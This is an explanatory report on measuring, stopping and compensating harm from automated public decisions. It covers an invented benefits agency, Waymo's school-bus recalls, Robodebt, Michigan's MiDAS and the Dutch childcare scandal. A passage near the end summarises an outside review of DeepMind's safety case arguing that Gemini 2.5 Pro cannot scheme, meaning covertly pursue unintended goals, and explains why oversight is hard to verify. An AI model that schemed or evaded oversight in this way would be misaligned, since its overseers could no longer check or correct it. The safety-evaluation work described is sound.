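If nothing has changed, chance will push the count above 171 less than once in ten years, on average. A sudden doubling would show up on the chart at once. But if the average rose by 10%, to 150, the count would exceed 171 only about once every six months. Over six months, the agency would have wrongly suspended about 350 more claims than expected.

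A *cumulative sum chart* detects small, lasting changes sooner by adding up the deviations. The agency could keep a running total:

new total = old total + this week's count − 143,

and reset it to zero whenever it becomes negative. The number 143 is halfway between the expected 136 and the 150 that the agency wants to detect. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds 50.

| Week | Wrongful suspensions | Running total |
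|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 8 |
| 2 | 144 | 9 |
| 3 | 158 | 24 |
| 4 | 147 | 28 |
| 5 | 139 | 24 |
| 6 | 162 | 43 |
| 7 | 155 | 55 |

No week comes close to 171, but the running total triggers an alarm in week 7. On average, this chart would detect a 10% rise after about eight weeks, with false alarms about as rare as on the first chart.

If the agency processes more claims, it should raise the expected number on both charts in proportion. It confirms many mistakes only after an appeal, which adds to the delay, so a chart of the model's flags would show a change sooner. The agency expects 873 flags a week, with a limit of 962. A 10% rise would take the average to 960, and nearly half of all weeks would cross the limit. However, the flags would not show that clerks had begun to miss more mistakes, so the agency needs to count both flags and confirmed mistakes.

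Updating the baseline can also hide drift. Suppose the average number of wrongful suspensions a week rises by 5% a year and the agency recalculates the expected number every January. Few weeks would exceed the recalculated three-sigma limit, but after five years the agency would expect 174 a week, more than today's limit. It should therefore keep the original baseline on the chart.

### Whether the rate has changed and whether it is acceptable

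The limit of 171 comes from the agency's own record, so it shows only whether a week is unusual. After hearing from claimants, someone with authority over the agency must decide how many wrongful suspensions families should have to bear. Suppose the ministry sets a maximum average of 160 a week.

| True average per week | Has the rate changed? | Is it acceptable? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | No | Yes | Keep looking for improvements |
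| 150 | Yes | Yes | Find the cause |
| 165 | Yes | No | Stop suspending claims |

If the ministry lowered the maximum to 120, the existing rate of 136 would become unacceptable even though nothing at the agency had changed. A single week with 165 wrongful suspensions does not show that the average is above 160. The agency could use a four-week average, because chance alone would almost never raise it from 136 to 160.

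### Error budgets

Google developed *site reliability engineering* to keep large online services running. Its engineers set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. Out of a million requests, 1,000 may fail, and this allowance is the *error budget*. Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, developers release only urgent fixes until the service meets its target again. Developers want to release quickly and operators want stability, so it helps that both have agreed to the rule beforehand.

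A maximum of 160 wrongful suspensions a week would give the invented agency a budget of 2,080 per quarter. Ordinary operation would use about 1,770, leaving 310. If a faulty update wrongly suspended an extra 250 claims on each of two days, the budget would run out, and the agency would stop changing the model. A release freeze like this works well for a website because new releases cause many of its failures. But the agency's existing model and clerks would still produce another 136 wrongful suspensions the following week, so the agency would have to stop suspending claims as well.

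A more basic objection from safety engineers is that an error budget accepts some failures, while safety engineering tries to prevent them all. Leveson argues that any occurrence of a hazard that engineers thought they had prevented should trigger a full review, even if nobody gets hurt. A team with plenty of error budget left might skip that review. A failure that leaves a family without money for food for a week also can't be undone, unlike a failed web page, which the user can easily reload.

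This is a good reason not to treat the budget as permission to fail, but a weaker reason to reject numerical limits, since a safety performance indicator may also allow one incident per 100 million kilometres. An agency that suspends thousands of claims will make some mistakes, and without a limit it has no agreed point at which to stop. It can set a budget of zero for failures that a safeguard should make impossible, such as the payment system ignoring a release date, and a larger budget for errors of judgement. It should correct every mistake under either budget. It also needs a separate budget for claimants with irregular earnings, because a rise in mistakes in that group could go unnoticed in the total.

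### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on.

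Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case, on 22 September, which did not lead to a citation. Another incident, in Atlanta, prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October. The regulator reasoned that similar incidents were likely, given how many miles the cars had driven. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the Atlanta incident also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its bus camera footage. Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo in a letter that it had found 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

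On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a software fix without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but the district complained that five violations had occurred after that letter. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

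Waymo refused to suspend service and said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass buses illegally and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the fix, so the recall officially recorded the defect but didn't change the cars.

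Waymo and the district used different thresholds. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, while the district expected no violations. Waymo could have been right about the comparison and still have fallen short of what the district and the law required.

Later counts showed that the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software fix had addressed a different problem, in which cars drove on to avoid blocking a bus.

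School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gives 23. The higher figure means five more violations in about eight weeks, so the fix had not ended them. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the earlier rate would have produced seven or eight violations. At that rate, chance alone would give five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the count could not show whether the fix had reduced the rate.

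In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The period after the fix may be longer, and the fleet may have driven more miles in it, so this does not show that the fix made things worse. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, since even the first known case did not produce one.

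The query could lead to another recall, although it is not a finding that the fix failed. On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two other problems. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

### Who can stop the system, and what replaces it

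In Austin, the school district had the cameras but could only ask Waymo to stop. Waymo could stop its cars but would lose business by doing so. NHTSA can demand a recall, but it opened its query almost 11 months after the first violation. Waymo's recall report does not specify how many violations would have required the company to suspend service.

Leveson suggests that an independent organisation may need to be responsible for monitoring and action, because project managers face conflicting pressures. Kroll and colleagues say that Boeing, for example, suppressed safety work on its 737 MAX under business pressure before a series of fatal accidents. The person who can stop a system should therefore not answer to anyone whose targets would suffer if it stopped. They should be reachable whenever the system is running and should need nobody's permission to stop it, but restarting it should require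 evidence that somebody has fixed the cause.

People also hesitate to stop a system if they have nothing to replace it. British police chiefs, for example, gave up their higher face-search threshold when forces complained about lost leads. Waymo has been readier to restrict its service when it could keep most of it running. After cars drove into flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits in April 2026 while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company took its cars off freeways after 13 incidents around construction zones. In Austin, by contrast, the school district was asking for more than eight hours without any service each school day. Keeping the cars away from bus routes at those times might have been a compromise, though a car can meet a school bus on many streets.

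The fallback must also be safe. Stopping in the road was not safe for driverless cars during the San Francisco blackout. If a hazardous state switches off an opioid risk score, the software must not show doctors a zero instead.

As a fallback, the invented agency can keep paying flagged claims while it investigates them. If investigations take three weeks, each week of the fallback would cost at most about £185,000 in payments on improper claims and would spare about 136 families a wrongful suspension. The ministry can approve that cost in advance, so nobody has to argue for it in an emergency.

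| Trigger | Who acts | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running total exceeds 50 | Data analyst | Look for the cause and tell the safety officer | Two working days |
| An unconfirmed suspension outlasts a payment date | Payments manager on duty | Release the money and check all other open suspensions | Same day |
| The four-week average exceeds 160 | Independent safety officer | Stop all new suspensions | Same day |

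If the safety officer misses the deadline, the payment system should automatically block new suspensions the next morning. The agency should also rehearse by stopping suspensions for one ordinary day a year. It might discover that the only person who knows how to stop them is on holiday, or that a second computer system keeps suspending claims.

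## Correct and compensate the harm that gets through

When the safety officer at the invented benefits agency stops all new suspensions, about 814 families are still waiting for money the agency has already withheld by mistake. The agency needs a procedure for correcting these mistakes, and it needs one on ordinary days too, because about 7,056 wrongful suspensions a year get past its clerks and supervisors.

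### Five steps after a suspension

1. Tell the family on the day the payment stops, by letter and by text message. The notice should give the reason, disclose that a model flagged the claim and explain how to reply.
2. Pause the effect. If the family disputes the suspension, the agency resumes payment until somebody has settled the dispute.
3. Let the family contest the decision before a reviewer who did not make it, who can obtain new evidence and who can release the money without asking permission.
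4. Restore what the family lost, including bank charges, late rent fees and free school meals as well as the payments themselves.
5. Search for everyone else affected by the same fault, whether or not they have complained.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry into an unlawful Australian debt programme, recommended that the country's benefits agency not pursue a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. It also said that people affected by automated government decisions should have a clear way to seek a review and a plain explanation of how the process works.

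Agencies can be tempted to skip the pause. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a case in which the state ordered workers to repay benefits before it could determine whether they had protested or appealed in time. *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a judge approved a settlement of about $55 million.

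Up to 14,400 suspensions a year are correct, and pausing them during a review costs the invented agency money. If all 14,400 claimants disputed the decision and each review took six weeks, the agency would pay out £17.3 million on improper claims, before recovering any of it. If reviews took two weeks, it would pay at most £5.8 million.

### Two weeks instead of six

Quick correction matters even more to families whose claims were correct. Suppose that the six weeks of an average wrongful suspension divide as follows.

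| Stage | Now | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The notice reaches the family | 1 week | Same day |
| The family sends evidence | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| The file waits for a reviewer | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Total | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |

The number of families affected at any moment is proportional to the time in the hazardous state, so faster correction would reduce it from 814 to 271 with no change to the model. Developers would have to remove two-thirds of the model's wrong flags to achieve the same reduction through the model alone. The agency would still make as many mistakes, so faster correction does not replace prevention.

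The agency may not need many more reviewers. If the queue stays at three weeks, the reviewers already finish as many files each week as they receive. They need temporary help to clear two weeks' worth of files, then some spare capacity for busy periods.

But faster appeals help only the families who appeal. If 30% of families appeal and get their money back in two weeks, while the rest still wait six, the average wait is 4.8 weeks and about 651 families are without their money at any moment. Three real cases show how many people an appeals system can miss.

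### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging the income in their tax records over a longer period, although the law required it to consider what they had actually earned each fortnight. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The government issued a debt to anyone who could not explain the discrepancy between the estimate and the earnings they had reported. The averaging was a fixed rule and involved no machine learning.

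Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging, although some people did owe money once officials recalculated their debts properly.

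The missing safeguard was a check of actual earnings before the government raised a debt. Without it, people had to disprove the estimate, sometimes years later. Appeals could have exposed the problem. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that the method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts based on averaging and 114 in which it did. The government lost 79% of these cases, yet it neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor changed its method. Few outsiders knew of the rulings because the hearings were private.

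The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Robodebt Royal Commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions. It advises agencies to report to senior executives every quarter on how many decisions the tribunal overturned and how many cases ended in settlement or withdrawal. Such a report in 2017 could have protected many people, since the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* cites 681,292 income reviews from early that year onwards. But a count might not have been enough, because ministers and senior officials had pressed ahead after government lawyers raised doubts about income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

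A first Robodebt settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were reckless about it, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Eligible claimants include people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a debt contributed to that death. The government had expected the wider package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of the scheme at more than A$2.4 billion.

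### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment fraud and set penalties. It also applied fixed rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in one batch of overturned findings, 72% had come from averaging a person's wages over a quarter, a method similar to Robodebt's.

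The state had removed human judgement from many decisions. According to Michigan Public (2016), the state's auditor found that many people never received notice of the accusation. They had 30 days to contest it, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. The auditor also found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal. The state could have discovered this from a monthly count of appeal results while the computer was still deciding cases, which it did until August 2015.

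The state eventually reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. The table uses figures from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
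| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the others, so the table does not show how many mistakes the investigators prevented. It does show that many wrong findings remained even when a person was involved. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The state says that most of these claimants had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud.

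Michigan announced more than $20.8 million in unemployment insurance fraud refunds in 2017. Two years later, the state was still looking for roughly 500 people who were due refunds, according to State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). A separate lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the computer stopped deciding cases. Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* says that more than 3,000 people could share it. The agency had put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves. A 2019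 ruling by the state's Supreme Court had also reduced the number eligible.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the office had used a self-learning model to select applications for checks, and that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials, not the model, decided how much parents had to repay. They applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to return a whole year's benefit. A better model might have selected fewer honest parents, but the rule would still have ruined some of those the model selected.

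The office lacked safeguards to keep repayments in proportion to the error and to give families a fair hearing before their money stopped. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families, which provided an early count. If the office had then looked for other families it had treated the same way, it would have found a much larger problem.

The office that now compensates parents has made many mistakes of its own. According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), about 69,600 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and the office had recognised 43,753 as victims. It had initially turned away about 14,740 of these victims, or a third, after a quick test. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing that test, and the office might have recognised some of them too after a full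 assessment.

Delays have also continued. The ministry told parliament in *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) that the office had missed 14,083 of 17,937 court-ordered deadlines for decisions. The government hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. An agency that sets up a compensation office should therefore measure that office's error rate and delays as carefully as those of the original system.

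### What appeals leave out

In Michigan, appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. If 92% of these appeals succeeded, in line with the auditor's figure, they corrected about 4,560 wrong findings. The state's later review corrected another 44,100 in cases without an appeal. Appeals alone would therefore have uncovered only about 9% of the known mistakes.

The success rate of appeals can overstate or understate how often the original decisions were wrong. In Michigan, 92% of appeals succeeded, compared with a 70% reversal rate among cases that nobody had appealed, perhaps because people with stronger cases were more likely to appeal. In Australia, the tribunal accepted averaging in 21% of the cases that the Royal Commission counted, but the Commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. Settlements also make success rates harder to interpret.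 The Dutch compensation office fully or partly upheld 37% of the objections it formally decided, but it closed almost half of all objections without a decision, often by reaching an agreement with the parent.

The number of appeals is also a poor guide to the number of people harmed. The Royal Commission's 545 tribunal cases amount to about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that people may lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek a review. Appealing to the tribunal is free, but the median case involving Australia's benefits agency took 16 weeks from application to outcome in 2023–24. Somebody with no money for food may not be able to wait that long, even with a strong case.

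If the people most likely to suffer a mistake are also the least able to appeal, the number of appeals can hide how much more often they suffer mistakes. At the invented agency, claimants with irregular earnings suffer about 2,820 wrongful suspensions a year and everyone else about 4,230. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second appeal, the agency will see about 280 appeals from the first group and 1,270 from the second. It might conclude that claimants with irregular earnings suffer 18% of the mistakes, when they suffer 40%.

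A successful appeal should therefore start a search for similar cases. This is fairly simple when the fault is in a fixed rule, because an agency can list every debt calculated by averaging. A fault in a learned model may be harder to describe, so the invented agency could run a corrected model on old claims and reopen every suspension the new version would not have flagged. It should also investigate a random sample of the remaining suspensions, since both versions may make the same mistake.

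### Automatic payments or individual claims

After the search, the agency must decide whether to pay people automatically or ask them to claim. Australia's 2021 settlement did not require people to register, but its 2026 settlement does, and only about 34.4% of the group registered. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), those who did not register receive nothing, although the settlement can still bind them. Any money left at the end returns to the government.

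Beach considered the registration rate neither impressively high nor troublingly low. The case had received wide publicity, but he acknowledged that many of the people affected probably struggle with bureaucracy. Their difficulty is a good reason not to require registration when the government already knows whom it charged. Those who did register can choose between two kinds of payment. The dates in the table come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

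| | Fixed payment | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A$1,750, or A$1,000 for people with no clear financial loss | Depends on the harm, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness |
| Evidence | None for the larger payment; proof of some loss for the smaller one | Details of each loss, with supporting documents |
| Expected payment | October 2026 to March 2027 | From mid-2028 |

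Fixed payments arrive more than a year sooner, but someone who lost a weekend's sleep receives the same amount as someone who lost a home. Assessing claims individually can account for that difference, but it adds administrative costs. The government will pay up to A$60 million to administer the settlement, on top of the compensation.

The Dutch scheme shows that a large fixed payment can also be expensive to administer. Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000, so the office must check closely who qualifies, and about 25,500 applicants either did not qualify or dropped out. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which the main compensation payments made up just over €1.7 billion. The rest covers debt repayment and family support as well as administration.

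The invented agency could automatically return the withheld money and add £50 for each week of delay. The extra payments would cost £2.1 million a year if the average delay were six weeks and £0.7 million if it were two, so the agency would save money by correcting mistakes sooner. The Dutch scheme also adds €500 for each half-year that a parent's problems lasted. But a financial incentive cannot replace staff, as the missed court deadlines show. The agency must also ensure that compensation does not reduce a family's next benefit payment. Australia is changing its laws so that Robodebt compensation is exempt from tax and does not count as income for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

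Families with larger losses would still need to claim, and the law must specify what they have to prove. In a negligence case, they would normally have to show that the agency had been careless, whereas under *strict liability* they would need to show only that its mistake had caused their loss. Strict liability would have helped the Robodebt claimants, whose later claim of misfeasance in public office depended on proving what officials knew. They obtained the necessary documents only because a government set up a Royal Commission.

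Strict liability has drawbacks, but on balance it suits wrongful suspensions, because the agency controls the process and keeps the records, while the family can do little to prevent the mistake. It could make an agency too cautious about pursuing fraud, or reluctant to admit mistakes that it would have to pay for, so an independent reviewer should decide whether a suspension was wrong. Strict liability could also let an agency pay for mistakes year after year without asking why they happened, so the agency should still have to investigate the cause. If a family claims for a lost home, the agency should supply the dates from its own log instead of asking the family to reconstruct them.

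## Make the safeguards auditable

A family claiming compensation and a ministry trying to find out how many claims are wrongly suspended both depend on the hypothetical agency's log, so both need someone independent to check it. An auditor can do this only if the agency has recorded why each safeguard exists, who runs it and what it did.

### Seven links from the loss to the record

Kroll and colleagues define *traceability* as the ability to track a system's design and behaviour back to the requirements or decisions behind them. According to Jatho and colleagues, STPA provides part of this, because each requirement traces back through an unsafe control action to a loss that somebody has declared unacceptable. Once a system is running, an auditor also needs to know who is responsible for each safeguard and where to find the evidence. The table shows one full row of the agency's register,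 with the column headings listed down the side.

| Link | Entry in the register |
|---|---|
| Loss | An entitled family goes without its money |
| Hazardous state | The agency suspends a correct claim |
| Safety constraint | The agency must discover a mistaken suspension and release the money before the next payment is due |
| Safeguard | The payment system releases the money if no clerk has confirmed the suspension by the day before payment |
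| Responsible person | The payments manager on duty |
| Indicator | Unconfirmed suspensions that outlast a payment date, with a threshold of zero |
| Record | The payment ledger, the log of automatic releases and the weekly tests with a dummy claim |

An auditor who starts from the losses can find harms that nobody is preventing. For example, the agency might list the end of free school meals as a loss but have no row with a safeguard for it.

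Auditors find other problems when they start from the records. Suppose an auditor picks a claim the agency suspended on 3 March and released on 19 March, after an appeal. The family missed a payment, but the automatic release never ran. The log shows that a clerk had confirmed the suspension, so the payment system worked as designed. But this safeguard covers only unconfirmed suspensions, although the constraint covers every mistaken one. The agency needs a second row for mistakes that a clerk has confirmed, perhaps with a rule that payment resumes as soon as the family disputes the decision.

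Decisions are harder to trace than events. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools automatically save every version of a program, but people record the reasons for changing a requirement in ad hoc notes, if at all. The agency could probably prove that the model's threshold was 0.70 on 3 March, but not who chose 0.70 or how many wrong flags they expected. Makers of physical systems often keep a design history file for such decisions. The agency could do the same, with a dated page for each change that gives the forecast, the alternatives and the approver's name.

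### How a safety case carries the chain

The register only lists safeguards, while a safety case gives the reasons for thinking they are good enough. It usually has three parts. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, *evidence* is a test result or record, and an *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and produced reusable templates for each part.

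The agency's top claim might be that using version 4.2 of the model to select claims for review is acceptably safe, provided clerks have half an hour for each file. Each row of the register supports a smaller claim. The row above supports the claim that no family misses a payment because of an unconfirmed suspension. The argument is that the payment system releases the money in time. The ledger and the weekly tests are the evidence, and the indicator shows when the claim has become false.

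Two of the templates deal with problems common in machine learning. One is for updates, since evidence about an old model may not apply to a new one. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this, the organisation shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, that the indicators stay within preset limits, and that someone approved the revised case. The other is for systems with several thresholds, which may conflict. If an update reduced wrong flags overall but increased them among claimants with irregular earnings, the agency would need to have decided in advance which threshold took priority.

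Lee and colleagues also examine a real pilot in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who normally score each bid for a government contract. No correct scores exist, so the safety case claims only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In a test on 200 synthetic bids, a person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The team's limit was 5%.

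An auditor should question this evidence. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 bids is less than half a bid, so the test cannot show which process is more consistent. The paper also uses one symbol for both the difference between the processes and the 2.8% itself, so it is unclear which of them the 5% limits. If it limits the difference, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and the new process would still pass. Two reviewers who agree may also both be wrong. The template does not prevent these weaknesses, but it makes them easier to find by setting the claim beside the evidence.

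### What outsiders could not find in one safety case

In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case by six outsiders, who spent about four person-months on it. They praised its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, but could not find several things an auditor would need. The table pairs each gap with what the invented agency might write in its own case.

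| Missing from the published case | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails | Model 4.2, the payment system, 15 clerks and their supervisors |
| Who will use it: "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Clerks reviewing flagged claims in the districts listed |
| A definition of severe harm | An entitled family misses a payment |
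| How oversight works, including who can stop the model | The safety officer can stop all new suspensions the same day |
| Measurable triggers for reassessing the case | A new model version, more than 962 flags in a week, or a month with fewer than 15 clerks |

The last gap is especially important for a system that keeps changing. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but it did not tie that period to anything measurable. The case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them, such as planning and awareness of the model's own situation, because they make a model more useful.

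Barrett and colleagues also looked for counterexamples to the case's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The case infers from this assumption that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers conclude that ordinary controls can fail without deception, which weakens a central step in the argument.

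The reviewers' findings are limited because they had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to approve a deployment or had published it as research. A document missing from the publication may exist inside the company. Still, outsiders cannot check a claim about oversight if they do not know what the oversight consists of. The reviewers recommend that developers let trusted outsiders run evaluations, read logs and watch the controls in operation.

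### Five tests that do not rely on the agency's summary

These tests take evidence directly from the claims, the model and the staff, because an auditor who only reads the agency's reports will repeat any mistakes in them.

1. **Redraw the sample.** The auditor chooses 300 stopped payments at random from the bank's records rather than from the agency's log. If the log omits 2% of suspensions, a sample of this size will almost certainly (99.8%) include at least one of them. A sample drawn from the log could never reveal the omission. Investigators then decide afresh whether each claim was correct, which takes about 150 hours at half an hour per file.

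2. **Replay logged cases.** The auditor runs old claims through the saved version of the model and compares the scores with those in the log. A mismatch may mean that somebody altered the log, that the agency was using a different version from the one it recorded, or that the input data have changed. To make this test possible, the agency must keep each version of the model and the data as they stood on the day. Matching scores show that the log is faithful, not that the scores were right.

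3. **Seed errors.** The agency already tests its clerks with known mistakes, but its managers choose the files. The auditor should prepare a separate set. If the agency reports that clerks catch 70% of 320 wrong flags and they catch only 55% of the auditor's 100, chance would explain a gap that large less than once in 100 times. The agency's files were probably easier, or the clerks had recognised them.

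4. **Interview staff.** The auditor speaks to clerks individually, without their managers, and asks what they do when the queue grows. Someone should also ask the manager on duty to demonstrate how to stop suspensions. If the manager has to look for the instructions, the same-day deadline is doubtful.

5. **Follow a crossed threshold.** The auditor recalculates each indicator from the original records, lists every time it crossed its threshold and looks for a dated response. When the running total of wrongful suspensions passed 50 in week 7, for example, the data analyst had two working days to investigate and tell the safety officer. The auditor should also check whether anyone raised a threshold shortly before a crossing, and whether an unusual number of results stop just below the limit.

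The first and third tests produce rates, so the auditor should publish a margin of error with each. The fifth test needs no sampling, because thresholds are crossed so rarely that the auditor can examine every case.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, so the invented agency's model would qualify if the agency were in the EU. Under the Act, an agency that builds and uses its own model is both a *provider*, which develops a system, and a *deployer*, which uses it.

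The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, law enforcement and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in service when the duties take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

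In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 (2025) on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not bind state or city bodies, such as Michigan's unemployment agency or Detroit's police. The White House has also obtained voluntary commitments from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters (2026) reports the deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

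| Provision | Main duty | Date | What organisations must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (risk management) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | December 2027 or August 2028 | Whatever the provider chooses to test |
| Article 12 (logging) | Build systems that automatically record events relevant to risk | December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing, but the records make counting possible |
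| Article 14 (human oversight) | Design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing; no minimum catch rate |
| Article 26 (deployers) | Assign competent overseers, monitor use, and keep logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing |
| Article 72 (post-market monitoring) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life | August 2026, but disputable | Performance, in a form the provider chooses |
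| Article 73 (serious incidents) | Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days | August 2026, but disputable | Serious harms and breaches of fundamental rights, one by one |
| M-25-21 | Test before use, assess impacts, monitor, train staff, provide oversight and appeals, and consult the public | April 2026 | Nothing specific |
| White House commitments | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | Nothing specific |
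| White House commitments | Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Unknown until the standards appear |

None of these provisions requires an organisation to count how often it enters a hazardous state. Article 72 comes closest, since it requires providers to collect relevant data "actively and systematically", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A provider could meet that duty by counting wrongful suspensions, but might also argue that accuracy figures are enough. Article 73 mostly concerns harm that has already happened, so a regulator who relied on it would not hear about the many hazardous states that caused no harm.

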